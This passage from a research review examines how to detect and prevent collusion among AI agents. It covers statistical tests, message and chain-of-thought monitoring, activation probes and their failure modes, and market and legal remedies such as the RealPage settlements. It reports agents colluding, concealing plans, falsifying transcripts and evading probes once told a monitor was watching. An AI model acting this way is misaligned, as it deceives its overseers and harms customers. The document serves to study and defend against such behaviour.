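Busy pages were also a problem because nearly every visitor edits them. Adding just eight general pages, including the wiki's front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Murtuza left these pages out of the permutation test but kept them in the counts of each behaviour, because the agents repeatedly vandalised the front page and the moderator repeatedly restored it.

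Murtuza also found that pages had fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and concluded that deletions tended to discourage the agents. That may be right, but moderators are more likely to notice and delete a page when it is being edited heavily, and edits to many of those pages would have slowed anyway.

### Measuring shared information

Mutual information measures how much we learn about one agent's action by knowing another's. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move equally often. The mutual information is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, if we can infer that player's move exactly from another player's, and 0 if the other player's move doesn't help us predict it. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) found that this measure was a good indicator of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors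 and in poker. Honest players of these games have little reason to move together, but the measure would flag many honest petrol stations because their prices all follow the price of oil.

Comparing agents with one another can also miss a plan that is visible only in the whole group's behavior. Suppose two agents each post a random-looking 0 or 1, and a third acts only when the digits match. Neither digit alone helps predict what the third agent will do, but together they predict it perfectly. Riedl and Rosas (2026) call this synergistic information in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, and distinguish it from redundant information, which several agents each carry, and unique information, which only one carries.

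Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of Riedl's tests uses this score:

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

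I is mutual information, V is the group's error and X is one agent's guess. A positive score means the group's error predicts the next error better than the separate contributions of the individual guesses added together.

Over all 600 groups, the scores were clearly higher than in shuffled data. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The test could show that such groups tend to coordinate, but not which ones did. A second test, based on pairs of agents, picked out 32% of the groups, but its results depended on how Riedl prepared the data. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges instead of two and compared the groups with agents that follow a fixed search rule, the overall effect disappeared except in groups told to think about what the other agents might do.

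These measures need long records, because small samples can make unrelated behaviour look connected. The full calculation is also impractical for six or more agents, so researchers usually examine pairs or trios and may miss plans that involve more agents. Riedl and Rosas point out that agents behaving identically provide only redundant information. A test for synergy could therefore overlook many copies of one model carrying out the same plan.

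A high coordination score does not prove wrongdoing. Riedl's agents, for example, were following their instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* still lists detecting collusion from partial records among the research the foundation would like to fund.

### Few events and secret records

An army can log everything its own agents do, but it sees only fragments of what an opponent's agents do. It can therefore test more easily whether its agents are misleading their commander than whether they have made an unauthorised truce with the opponent's agents. Investigators could use a permutation test on the agent that summarises reports and the agent that checks the plan. They would count the plans in which both agents left out a warning, then randomly rematch the checking agent's records with summaries from similar plans to estimate how often this would happen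 by chance.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of plans. If both agents left out a warning in the same two of five plans, random rematching would produce that overlap one time in ten. For the same four of 20 plans, it would do so about once in 4,800 times. Even then, both agents might have independently overlooked warnings that were badly written. Investigators would need the agents' messages, or a rerun with a different model, to rule out correlated failure.

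Screens for a sudden shift could flag a drop in clashes between opposing patrols, but bad weather or an enemy withdrawal could cause the same drop. Mutual information is even less useful between opponents, because each side in a crisis reacts to the other's moves, so their actions will be closely linked even without collusion. Drone logs also contain less data for such measures than their size suggests. Each drone can report its position every second, but successive positions are nearly the same, so a thousand readings from one flight are much closer to one independent observation than to a thousand.

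An army could use exercises to measure a test's false-alarm rate and recall before applying it to real logs. It would run the same agents through hundreds of simulated operations, with and without a way to communicate. Those rates may not hold in war, when agents face situations that the exercises left out. Secrecy also makes simple errors harder to catch. If intelligence and planning units keep separate logs with different clocks and different names for the same operation, a program could fail to match them, as Murtuza's did. Few people would have the clearance to check why it found nothing.

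## Detecting coordination from messages, reasoning and model internals

Besides observing an agent's behaviour, the company that runs it can usually read the messages it exchanges with others, and often the chain of thought it writes before acting. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also record the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. An army with its own staff of planning agents could collect all three from every agent. Two rival petrol retailers would each have this kind of access only to their own agent. If both rent the same model, its supplier may be the only company able to compare the two agents.

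### Plans that agents do not carry out

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents told each other with what they did. Teams of agents discussed a shared job, such as dividing software tasks between engineers with different skills, and then each agent chose an action. The researchers could calculate the reward for any combination of choices, so they knew how far each team fell short of the best possible result, which they call regret. If the best division of the tasks is worth 100 points and the team's division is worth 85, the regret is 15.

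A team can also do badly through poor planning, so regret alone does not show collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. They define the suspected colluders' advantage as the other agents' average regret minus the suspects' average regret. If two suspects have regrets of 1 and 3 and the other agents have regrets of 5 and 7, the suspects' advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. An advantage can arise by luck, so the researchers compare it with the same pair's advantage in runs without a private channel.

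In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents had a private channel, with no hint that they might misuse it. This was repeated with 19 models. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It also raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often choose harmless actions.

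They also conclude that most models have a propensity to collude, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1-mini did gain over 50 pairs of runs, but the researchers had picked it for the larger test because its first results were high. Some of the private talk looks like ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and added, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to talk, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

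Directly instructing the pair to maximise its joint reward worked better, increasing its advantage in 15 of the 19 models. Even then, colluding agents built on Kimi K2 passed over tasks that would have earned them higher rewards, including in runs where they chose first.

Ratings of messages are also uncertain. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts on three questions. GPT-5.4's ranking of the transcripts correlated with theirs at 0.67 on whether collusion had occurred, but only at about 0.4 on more detailed questions about manipulation. The people often disagreed with one another too, and GPT-5.4's ratings matched the consensus about as closely as an individual person's did.

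An operator should therefore compare agents' messages with their actions. If two agents on a military staff discuss withholding a report from the commander but it still arrives, they have done no harm yet, though the operator has good reason to check their other work. An operator that cannot read every message could start with those from agents that control what others need. In a simulated hospital, colluders achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that distributed supplies. Even an operator that reads every message may miss collusion, because agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text.

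### Honest reasoning and high prices

Investigators learned a great deal about the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' chains of thought, because the agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. A pricing agent has less reason to write anything incriminating, because keeping prices high serves its principal.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether collusion goes together with misleading reasoning. They ran pairs of agents built on nine models for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, and tested eight of the models again with three sellers. They compared the causes agents named in their reasoning, such as a rival's price, with those a statistical analysis found in the price and sales records. They also compared how cooperative the agents were in their words and in their prices.

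The table shows the four models whose average profits were above the competitive level. The collusion index is based on profits, and the last two columns come from the runs with two sellers.

| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Accuracy about causes (1 is perfect) | Gap between words and prices (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
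| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

GPT-5's account of what drove its prices was the most accurate, but its profits were more than halfway to the monopoly level. A monitor that looks for dishonest reasoning would probably not flag it. An agent can truthfully describe how it keeps prices high without mentioning customers or the law.

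The claim in the paper's full title, that monitoring the chain of thought cannot detect collusion, is too strong. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could recognise coordination from the reasoning of the two Claude models. They tested whether misleading reasoning is a sign of collusion, but did not ask anyone to read the reasoning and find the colluders. Nine models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship between misleading reasoning and collusion.

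The method may partly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low accuracy score. In a typical run with three sellers, its prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. A price that hardly moves cannot help predict anything, so the analysis would find little influence between sellers even if each was watching the others closely. The measure of intent has a similar weakness because it counts a price as cooperative only if it is above the rival's last price, so two sellers both charging the monopoly price count as neutral.

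Reasoning can also mislead in the other direction, since agents may write about price wars that they never wage. Newer models tend to reveal less of their reasoning, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention coordination is even weaker evidence that none is happening. Ren and colleagues sort evidence about trading agents into five grades. They rank an agent's own explanation lowest, below records of its orders, reruns of its decisions, inspection of the model and confirmation from outside sources such as an exchange. A chain of thought is most useful as a lead to test. If it describes holding prices up, the operator can force a price cut in a copy of the market and see what happens.

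### How a probe works

An activation probe uses a model's internal activations to detect collusion, so the agent's messages need not reveal it. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect these lists from agents known to be colluding and agents known to be honest, usually at the end of a message. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents. They score a new message by computing the same weighted sum from its activations. With only two numbers and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, activations of 2 and 1 would score 1.0, and activations of 1 and 2 would score −0.4.

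Researchers usually report how well the scores separate real cases from honest ones as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three colluding groups score 9, 6 and 4, and two honest groups score 5 and 2. The colluding group scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

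Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test probes on groups of agents. In its main part, a committee of four agents chooses between two options in 50 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and defence. In half of the runs, two agents receive instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers trained probes on some fields and tested them on the others, using four open models. They combined the four agents' scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or the gap between the top two and the rest. The best combination had an AUROC of 1.00 with every model.

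The probes also worked in settings unlike those they were trained on. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through table talk. The best way of combining the probe scores achieved 0.99 or 1.00 with every model, while Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. Six other settings, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, were harder, with best results from 0.72 to 0.93 depending on the model. No single way of combining the scores was best everywhere.

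A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most collusion when false alarms are kept rare. With Meta's Llama model, one combination had an AUROC of 0.92 across the six harder settings but caught only 38% of the collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With Qwen3-32B, the best AUROC in these settings fell from 0.88 with two colluders among four agents to 0.64 with two among eight.

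### Agents that refused to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this with agents that received the instruction and refused it. They reused NARCBench's 50 cases, with committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents that discussed the case for four rounds and then voted. The refusers got the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along.

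A probe trained using the published method failed to distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published method, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's reimplementation of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a better probe by including refusers among the honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The probe had mostly been responding to the instruction and the refusers' extra sentence. Deleting text also gives a probe unfamiliar activations, which could account for some of the fall. In repeats with a code-review task and two other models, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the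 instruction probably carries most, but not all, of the signal.

Results from agents that received the instruction but never acted on it support the same conclusion. The better probe flagged 59% of the episodes in which the colluders made no private deal and did not vote for their target, compared with 90% of the episodes in which they acted on the instruction.

Using a probe to detect an instruction is useful when someone other than the operator has planted it, for example if an enemy hides one in a document that a military agent will summarise. The better probe usually raised an alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived. An alarm should not be the only evidence against an agent, though, because the agent may have refused to follow the instruction.

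### Scoring before the vote

A monitor can look better than it is if it scores an episode after the outcome is known. Mohsin and Rahman call an attempt at collusion successful if every colluder votes for the target, so a monitor that runs after the vote can detect success from the result alone. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target detected successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.990, but it caught nothing before the vote. For two language models that read the public discussion, AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The 0.67 also covers failed attempts, which are harder to spot.

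In 57% of the 1,000 attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. To estimate how much any reader could learn from the discussion, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of the attempts, compared with 86% for the better probe. Most of that gap reflects evidence missing from the public discussion, whereas the probe could use activations shaped by the secret instruction. Attempts with no public argument also tended to fail, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

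### Evidence of a decision

Activations do contain some information about what an agent has decided. In another set of episodes, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. About three-quarters colluded. A probe trained to separate colluders from refusers cannot succeed by detecting the instruction, because both groups received it. The table compares this probe with the better of the two instruction-trained probes, which learned from colluders, refusers and honest agents.

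| Test | AUROC, trained on instructed colluders | AUROC, trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, with the instruction | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders against refusers, without the instruction | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that freely joined against those that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a goal trained into them against honestly trained agents | 0.995 | 0.93 |

For the last test, the researchers trained a copy of the model on colluders' replies with the instruction removed, so that the goal was in the weights and not in any prompt. These agents voted 96% of the time for the option that the evidence did not support, while agents trained on honest replies never did. Both probes could tell the two kinds of agent apart, even from messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target.

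That is encouraging, because training could give agents a goal that nobody wrote down. But the test covered only ten cases, and the probes may have picked up traces of the colluders' style rather than their goal. The alarm thresholds also did not carry over well. The probe trained on instructed colluders flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest training. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms, but caught only 14% of the groups with the trained-in goal.

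Detection works least well on collusion that nobody instructed or trained. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work but could not send each other enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by approving work it could not verify, but agents said so in only two of those rounds. The best of five detection methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. Some of the approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

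Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored an AUROC of 0.50 on episodes released by that task's creators. A simple word counter scored 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discussed their collusion openly. A probe trained on secret committee plots may have little to detect in a pair of pricing agents that collude tacitly, without instruction or a private deal.

Agents can also try to evade a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was watching their internal states, recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, recall fell to 55%. Most of the lost recall came from a general drop in the probe's scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. These agents had no practice at evasion, and training against the probe could make them better at it.

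### How many alarms are real?

The probe trained on free choices is the closest to what an operator wants, since it responds more to the decision than to the instruction. With extra honest examples in its training, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose that agents collude in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. The results for 100,000 episodes would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
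|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| No collusion | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, or about 4%, are real. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, the operator spends 23 hours for each real case it finds and still misses more than half of the real cases. At a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same probe caught 24% of attempts. About 19% of the alarms would then be real, but 76 of the 100 cases would go undetected.

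Repeated alarms about one group are more convincing than a single alarm. If a group colludes either every time or never, and false alarms occur independently, alarms in both of two episodes raise the probability of collusion from 4% to 67%. The independence assumption is doubtful, because this probe's worst mistakes involved honest agents that coordinated in private, and a team that works that way could set it off repeatedly.

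An alarm of this quality can justify a closer look, such as reading the private messages or rerunning the task without the private channel, but not shutting down a planning staff in the middle of an operation.

### What to ask of a monitor's seller

A buyer should first find out which records the monitor uses and whether the agents can change them. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, and Ren and colleagues recommend having at least one source of evidence outside the agent's control at every stage of its work. If the monitor uses activations, the buyer also needs access to them. Most models that a company can use only over the internet don't provide this access, so the supplier would have to run the probe.

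Most of the checks below follow Mohsin and Rahman's proposed protocol. The results in the last column are also theirs, except those on actions, which come from Nakamura and colleagues.

| Check | What it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score every attempt before its outcome is known | A monitor that detects only the result | A rule based on votes went from an AUROC of 0.990 to catching nothing |
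| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | A monitor that detects only the instruction | The published kind of probe scored 0.46 |
| Test again with the instruction removed | The same weakness in a better probe | AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 |
| Compare with message length, speaking order and similar features | A test that is too easy | These features alone scored 0.88 against ordinary honest agents |
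| Estimate what the best reader of the public messages could find | An unfair comparison with text monitors | That reader caught 5% of attempts |
| Report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with the number of honest episodes | A good AUROC with a poor alarm | Recall was 45% and 24%; 1,900 honest episodes allow only about two false alarms at 0.1% |
| Set the threshold on the buyer's own honest episodes | A false-alarm rate that holds only in the seller's tests | A 1% rate became 2.5% or 4% on a new task |
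| Tell the agents about the monitor | A monitor that works only on unsuspecting agents | Recall fell from 87% to as low as 55% |
| Include collusion that nobody instructed | A monitor that has learned one kind of plot | AUROC was 0.50 |
| Compare flagged messages with later actions | Alarms about plans that agents drop | A private channel raised collusive talk without a reliable change in actions |

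## Preventing collusion in markets

Because monitors are so unreliable, it helps to make collusion harder in the first place. Developers, firms, platforms and regulators can each weaken some of the conditions that sustain it, though doing so has drawbacks.

### What developers can change

A developer can try to train a model to avoid cartels, although the results from Vending-Bench Arena do not show what kind of training works. The developer can also adjust the model's activations while it runs. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this method on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, in the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues designed. The researchers replayed games from each round to find the moments when expected profits rose or fell most. They compared the model's activations at the 50 biggest shifts towards collusion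 with those at the 50 biggest shifts towards competition.

The difference between the two sets is called a steering vector. Pushing the activations towards the competitive side lowered the average price from 1.67 to 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The profit-based collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.01. The method also worked with three sellers and with different currency units.

Steering removes an agent's tendency to collude but not its opportunity to do so. It requires access to the model's internals, which most firms that rent a model over the internet don't have. Steering toward collusion raised the index to 0.78, and a firm with access could do the same.

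### Instructions and limits set by the firm

A firm can tell its agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, and the certification paper tried it with the small DeepSeek model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used a larger DeepSeek model and added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. All three studies used the same simulated market, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

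| Model | Added instruction | Runs | Average price without it | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | 5 | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The market is monitored | 7 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | Avoid collusion | 20 | 1.67 | 1.90 |

GPT-5-mini followed its instruction too closely, charging 1.04. Two sellers at that price earn about 90% less than they would at the competitive price, so few firms would keep such an instruction. With Garra's warning, prices were still above the competitive level in six of seven runs. Garra's statistical tests compare two sets of instructions rather than runs with and without the warning, so the drop in price could be due to chance.

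The small DeepSeek model charged customers more and earned less after receiving the instruction, which suggests confusion rather than restraint. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised its average price further, to 2.07. In the same research, these instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

Firms also have little reason to give such instructions, because collusion is profitable, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check whether firms had given them. A firm might also adopt collusive instructions without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with automatically improved instructions found stable ways to collude tacitly, and these also worked in markets the agents had not seen. The strategies were in readable text, so a firm that tunes its prompts for profit can have someone read the tuned prompts before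 using them.

Shortening an agent's horizon removes its reason to avoid a price war, but this can push prices too low. Two GPT-5-mini agents that considered only the current round charged 1.05, barely above cost. An agent that ignores the future may also neglect stock and customer loyalty.

Hiding rivals' prices makes it harder to notice when a firm undercuts a collusive price, but the firm loses information it could use to compete. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5-mini, prices came closest to the competitive level when they combined an instruction not to collude with unequal access to data. The average price was then 1.44, over only five runs.

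A firm can also block private messages between its agents and its rivals' agents. This prevents explicit deals over that channel, but it also prevents legitimate cooperation, such as two petrol retailers arranging to share a tanker. Agents can still collude tacitly, as Anthropic's did when they matched prices on a public board.

### How Institutional AI works

A platform that hosts competing sellers can watch all of them and change what they earn. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this with public rules and automatic penalties.

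Their agents represent two firms that choose how much of two products to make each round. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, the paper they set out to replicate, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total supply. Suppose the first firm can make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and limits supply to 60 units, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

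The rules take the form of a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, what moves it from one state to another, and the consequences. The system works as follows:

1. A program called the Oracle checks the market's history for firms that change output together, quantities that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising in one product.
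2. If these signs pass fixed thresholds, the Oracle opens a case.
3. A second program, the Controller, applies a penalty that the graph allows. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit. If the coordination persists, the Controller can suspend the firm from the market.
4. Before its next decision, each agent reads a notice giving both firms' status and explaining how to regain good standing. Two clean rounds can earn a credit that reduces a fine.
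5. The system records every action in a log that it can add to but not rewrite.

The penalties deter collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, each firm gains an extra 356 a round by colluding. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. A 75% fine deters it if the chance is at least 26%.

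Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with a market without rules and with one where the prompt contained a fixed ban on collusion and market division. They ran each condition 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5-mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their score, from 0 to 4, measures how much more the firms specialised and how much more one firm dominated each product than under competition.

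| | No rules | Written ban | Institutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the top score, severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5-mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5-mini agents scored worse with it. The same model had followed Keppo and colleagues' instruction to an extreme, so whether an instruction works depends on the market and the wording as well as the model. Under this ban, agents were told not to specialise but also to maximise their own profit, which partly means making more of the cheaper product.

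Institutional AI lowered the average score in all six pairings, but the score is a weak measure of harm to customers. If each firm in the example made 30 units of each product, the price would still be 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. The final score would be 0 because neither firm specialises, even if the Oracle detected that their quantities were identical. Lower profits don't show that customers were harmed less either, because the profit figures include the fines.

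The experiment also does not show how much the fines achieved, because agents received repeated instructions in the notices to spread their production, and no group received the notices without the fines. The system penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Without a comparison group of firms known to be competing, it is hard to tell how often the system would punish honest firms.

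### Rewarding price cuts

A platform can reward low prices instead of punishing high ones. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, which found that platforms can destabilise collusion by steering customers towards cheaper sellers. A shopping site might do this by listing those sellers first.

This makes cheating on a cartel more profitable. In the earlier example with a monopoly price of 7, a seller that cheats earns 28.1 in the first month, and collusion is stable if the discount factor is at least 0.53. If the better position brings that seller 20% more sales, its first-month profit rises to 33.75 and the threshold rises to 0.76, assuming that competitive profits stay the same. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 could still collude unless the better position brought a cheating seller about 78% more sales for a whole month.

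A seller that undercuts a collusive price loses its advantage almost at once if rivals match the cut within a day. A platform could therefore let the first seller to cut its price keep the top position for a while, even after the others match it. One drawback is that customers who care more about quality have to look further down the list. A platform that earns a commission on each sale may also lose money when prices fall.

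Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to protect the first seller that cuts its price from retaliation. If the other sellers retaliate with cuts of their own, the platform tops up the first seller's revenue. In the example, a price war costs the first seller 2.78 a month, so a top-up of that amount would remove the threat. If the rule works, sellers return to competitive prices and the platform pays nothing. However, colluding sellers could abuse it by taking turns to cut prices and staging a price war to collect the money.

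### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law mainly targets agreements. The American case against the rent-pricing company RealPage rests largely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. EU law covers agreements and "concerted practices". When collusion is tacit, investigators may find no message or contract to use as evidence.

The certification paper argues that the law has tolerated tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and that this justification doesn't hold for AI agents. It also questions whether the agents' reasoning can replace the missing evidence. As the researchers steered their agents from near-competitive to highly collusive behaviour, the average probability that a language model called the reasoning collusive stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven different models acting as judges also failed to track the change. But the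 researchers had altered these agents' activations, and ordinary agents sometimes describe their coordination openly, as the two Claude models did in Lee and Park's experiment.

A 2025 California law protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. It makes cases easier to bring, but it does not outlaw every price rise that results from agents reacting to each other.

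The European Commission has sometimes targeted the signals that help firms coordinate. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which the Commission got container-shipping companies to stop announcing future price rises they had not committed to. A similar rule could stop pricing agents from posting prices when nobody is buying, with little harm to customers. The rule would not stop agents from coordinating through the prices customers pay.

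### The RealPage settlements

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The department also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above competitive levels. Landlords could reject the recommendations (Fortune, 2025), but the department argued that they had unlawfully agreed to share data and to use software that aligned their prices.

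The government could challenge the landlords' contracts with RealPage as agreements. It would have had a harder case against landlords whose separate AI agents learned to follow one another's advertised rents.

Under the settlement that the department proposed in November 2025:

- The software may generally use only the landlord's own confidential data and public data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on other confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases.
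- Its current models may not use location data more detailed than the state.
- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

A later U.S. Department of Justice document describes the judgment as entered, meaning that the court has made it binding. Its terms make it harder for one landlord's software to track another's actual rents and vacancies. This mainly disadvantages landlords with little data of their own, so the settlement lets some of them use data from properties in another metropolitan area.

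The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* concludes that landlords can continue "mostly with business as usual". They can keep using the software, but losing access to rivals' current data is a real change. More importantly, the settlement still lets landlords use public rents and the same supplier, so their prices could still move together.

Other cases also ended in settlements. Fowler (2026), in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, reports that in March a judge approved the government's settlement with the landlord Greystar. LivCor, another landlord, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that by November a federal court had approved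 settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters. The defendants who settled with the renters deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court did not decide who was right. The settlements therefore give other software companies little guidance on what the law allows.

### Damages, new sellers and certification

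A regulator could make collusion less profitable without proving an agreement. Garra tested this by subtracting damages from the agents' profits. The damages grew with how far and for how long prices exceeded the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profits and did not know about the rule. Their collusion index fell from 0.57 to 0.08, compared with 0.24 after the warning. Garra took the idea from an economic model by Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change a cartel's long-run price, but damages that grow with the overcharge do change it.

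Fines worked less well in the certification paper's experiment, where another copy of the small DeepSeek model set the amounts. They reduced the index only from 0.44 to 0.39. These fines were usually a few percent of profits, but Garra's damages had also fallen to about 5% by the end, so size alone may not explain the difference. Garra's formula tied the penalty to the overcharge, which probably made it easier for agents to learn from. To use that formula, a real regulator would first have to estimate the competitive price, and if its estimate was too low, it would punish sellers with unusually high costs.

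Garra also added a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47. The two original agents then charged an average of 1.33, below the competitive price of 1.38 for the new market. Adding a seller weakens collusion and also increases ordinary competition, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. In a real market, someone would have to pay for a new seller that can supply customers, and prices below the competitive level could drive other sellers out.

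The certification paper proposes that AI agents should pass tests of their market behaviour before firms may use them. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Certification would let a regulator stop tacit collusion without finding evidence of an agreement. But it would be expensive, because an agent with a new model or prompt could behave differently and need another test.

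The paper goes too far in recommending that regulators assume reasoning agents will collude. In Lee and Park's experiment, only four of nine models earned more than the competitive profit. Tests in one market may also be a poor guide to how agents behave in another, since merely changing the currency unit moved the collusion index in most of the set-ups that Tran and Yu checked. Certification makes most sense for agents that will set prices in large markets with few sellers, where a mistake would affect many customers.

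### When agents can change their names

Idowu and colleagues sort human methods of preventing collusion into five groups and suggest how to adapt them to AI. They point out that copying or altering an agent can defeat two of these methods: sanctions, and leniency for the first member to report a cartel. The table extends this problem to the other three groups.

| Method | Human example | Version for AI agents | What fails when agents can be copied, altered or renamed |
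|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Reduce an agent's score, take away tools or exclude it from the market | A slightly altered copy can return with a clean record |
| Leniency for whistleblowers | The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing that cartel | Spare the first agent that reports the others | An agent that can start again under a new name has less to fear from silence |
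| Auditing | Authorities screen bids for suspicious patterns | Keep logs and replay past decisions | The audited version may no longer be in use, and several names can hide one seller's pattern |
| Market design | Bidders submit sealed bids | Limit what agents see, change their partners and bring in new sellers | The new sellers may be copies of the old ones and price in the same way |
| Governance | Independent monitors attend procurement meetings | Require documentation, staged releases and a way to shut agents down | Approval covers an old version, and shutting down one copy leaves others running |

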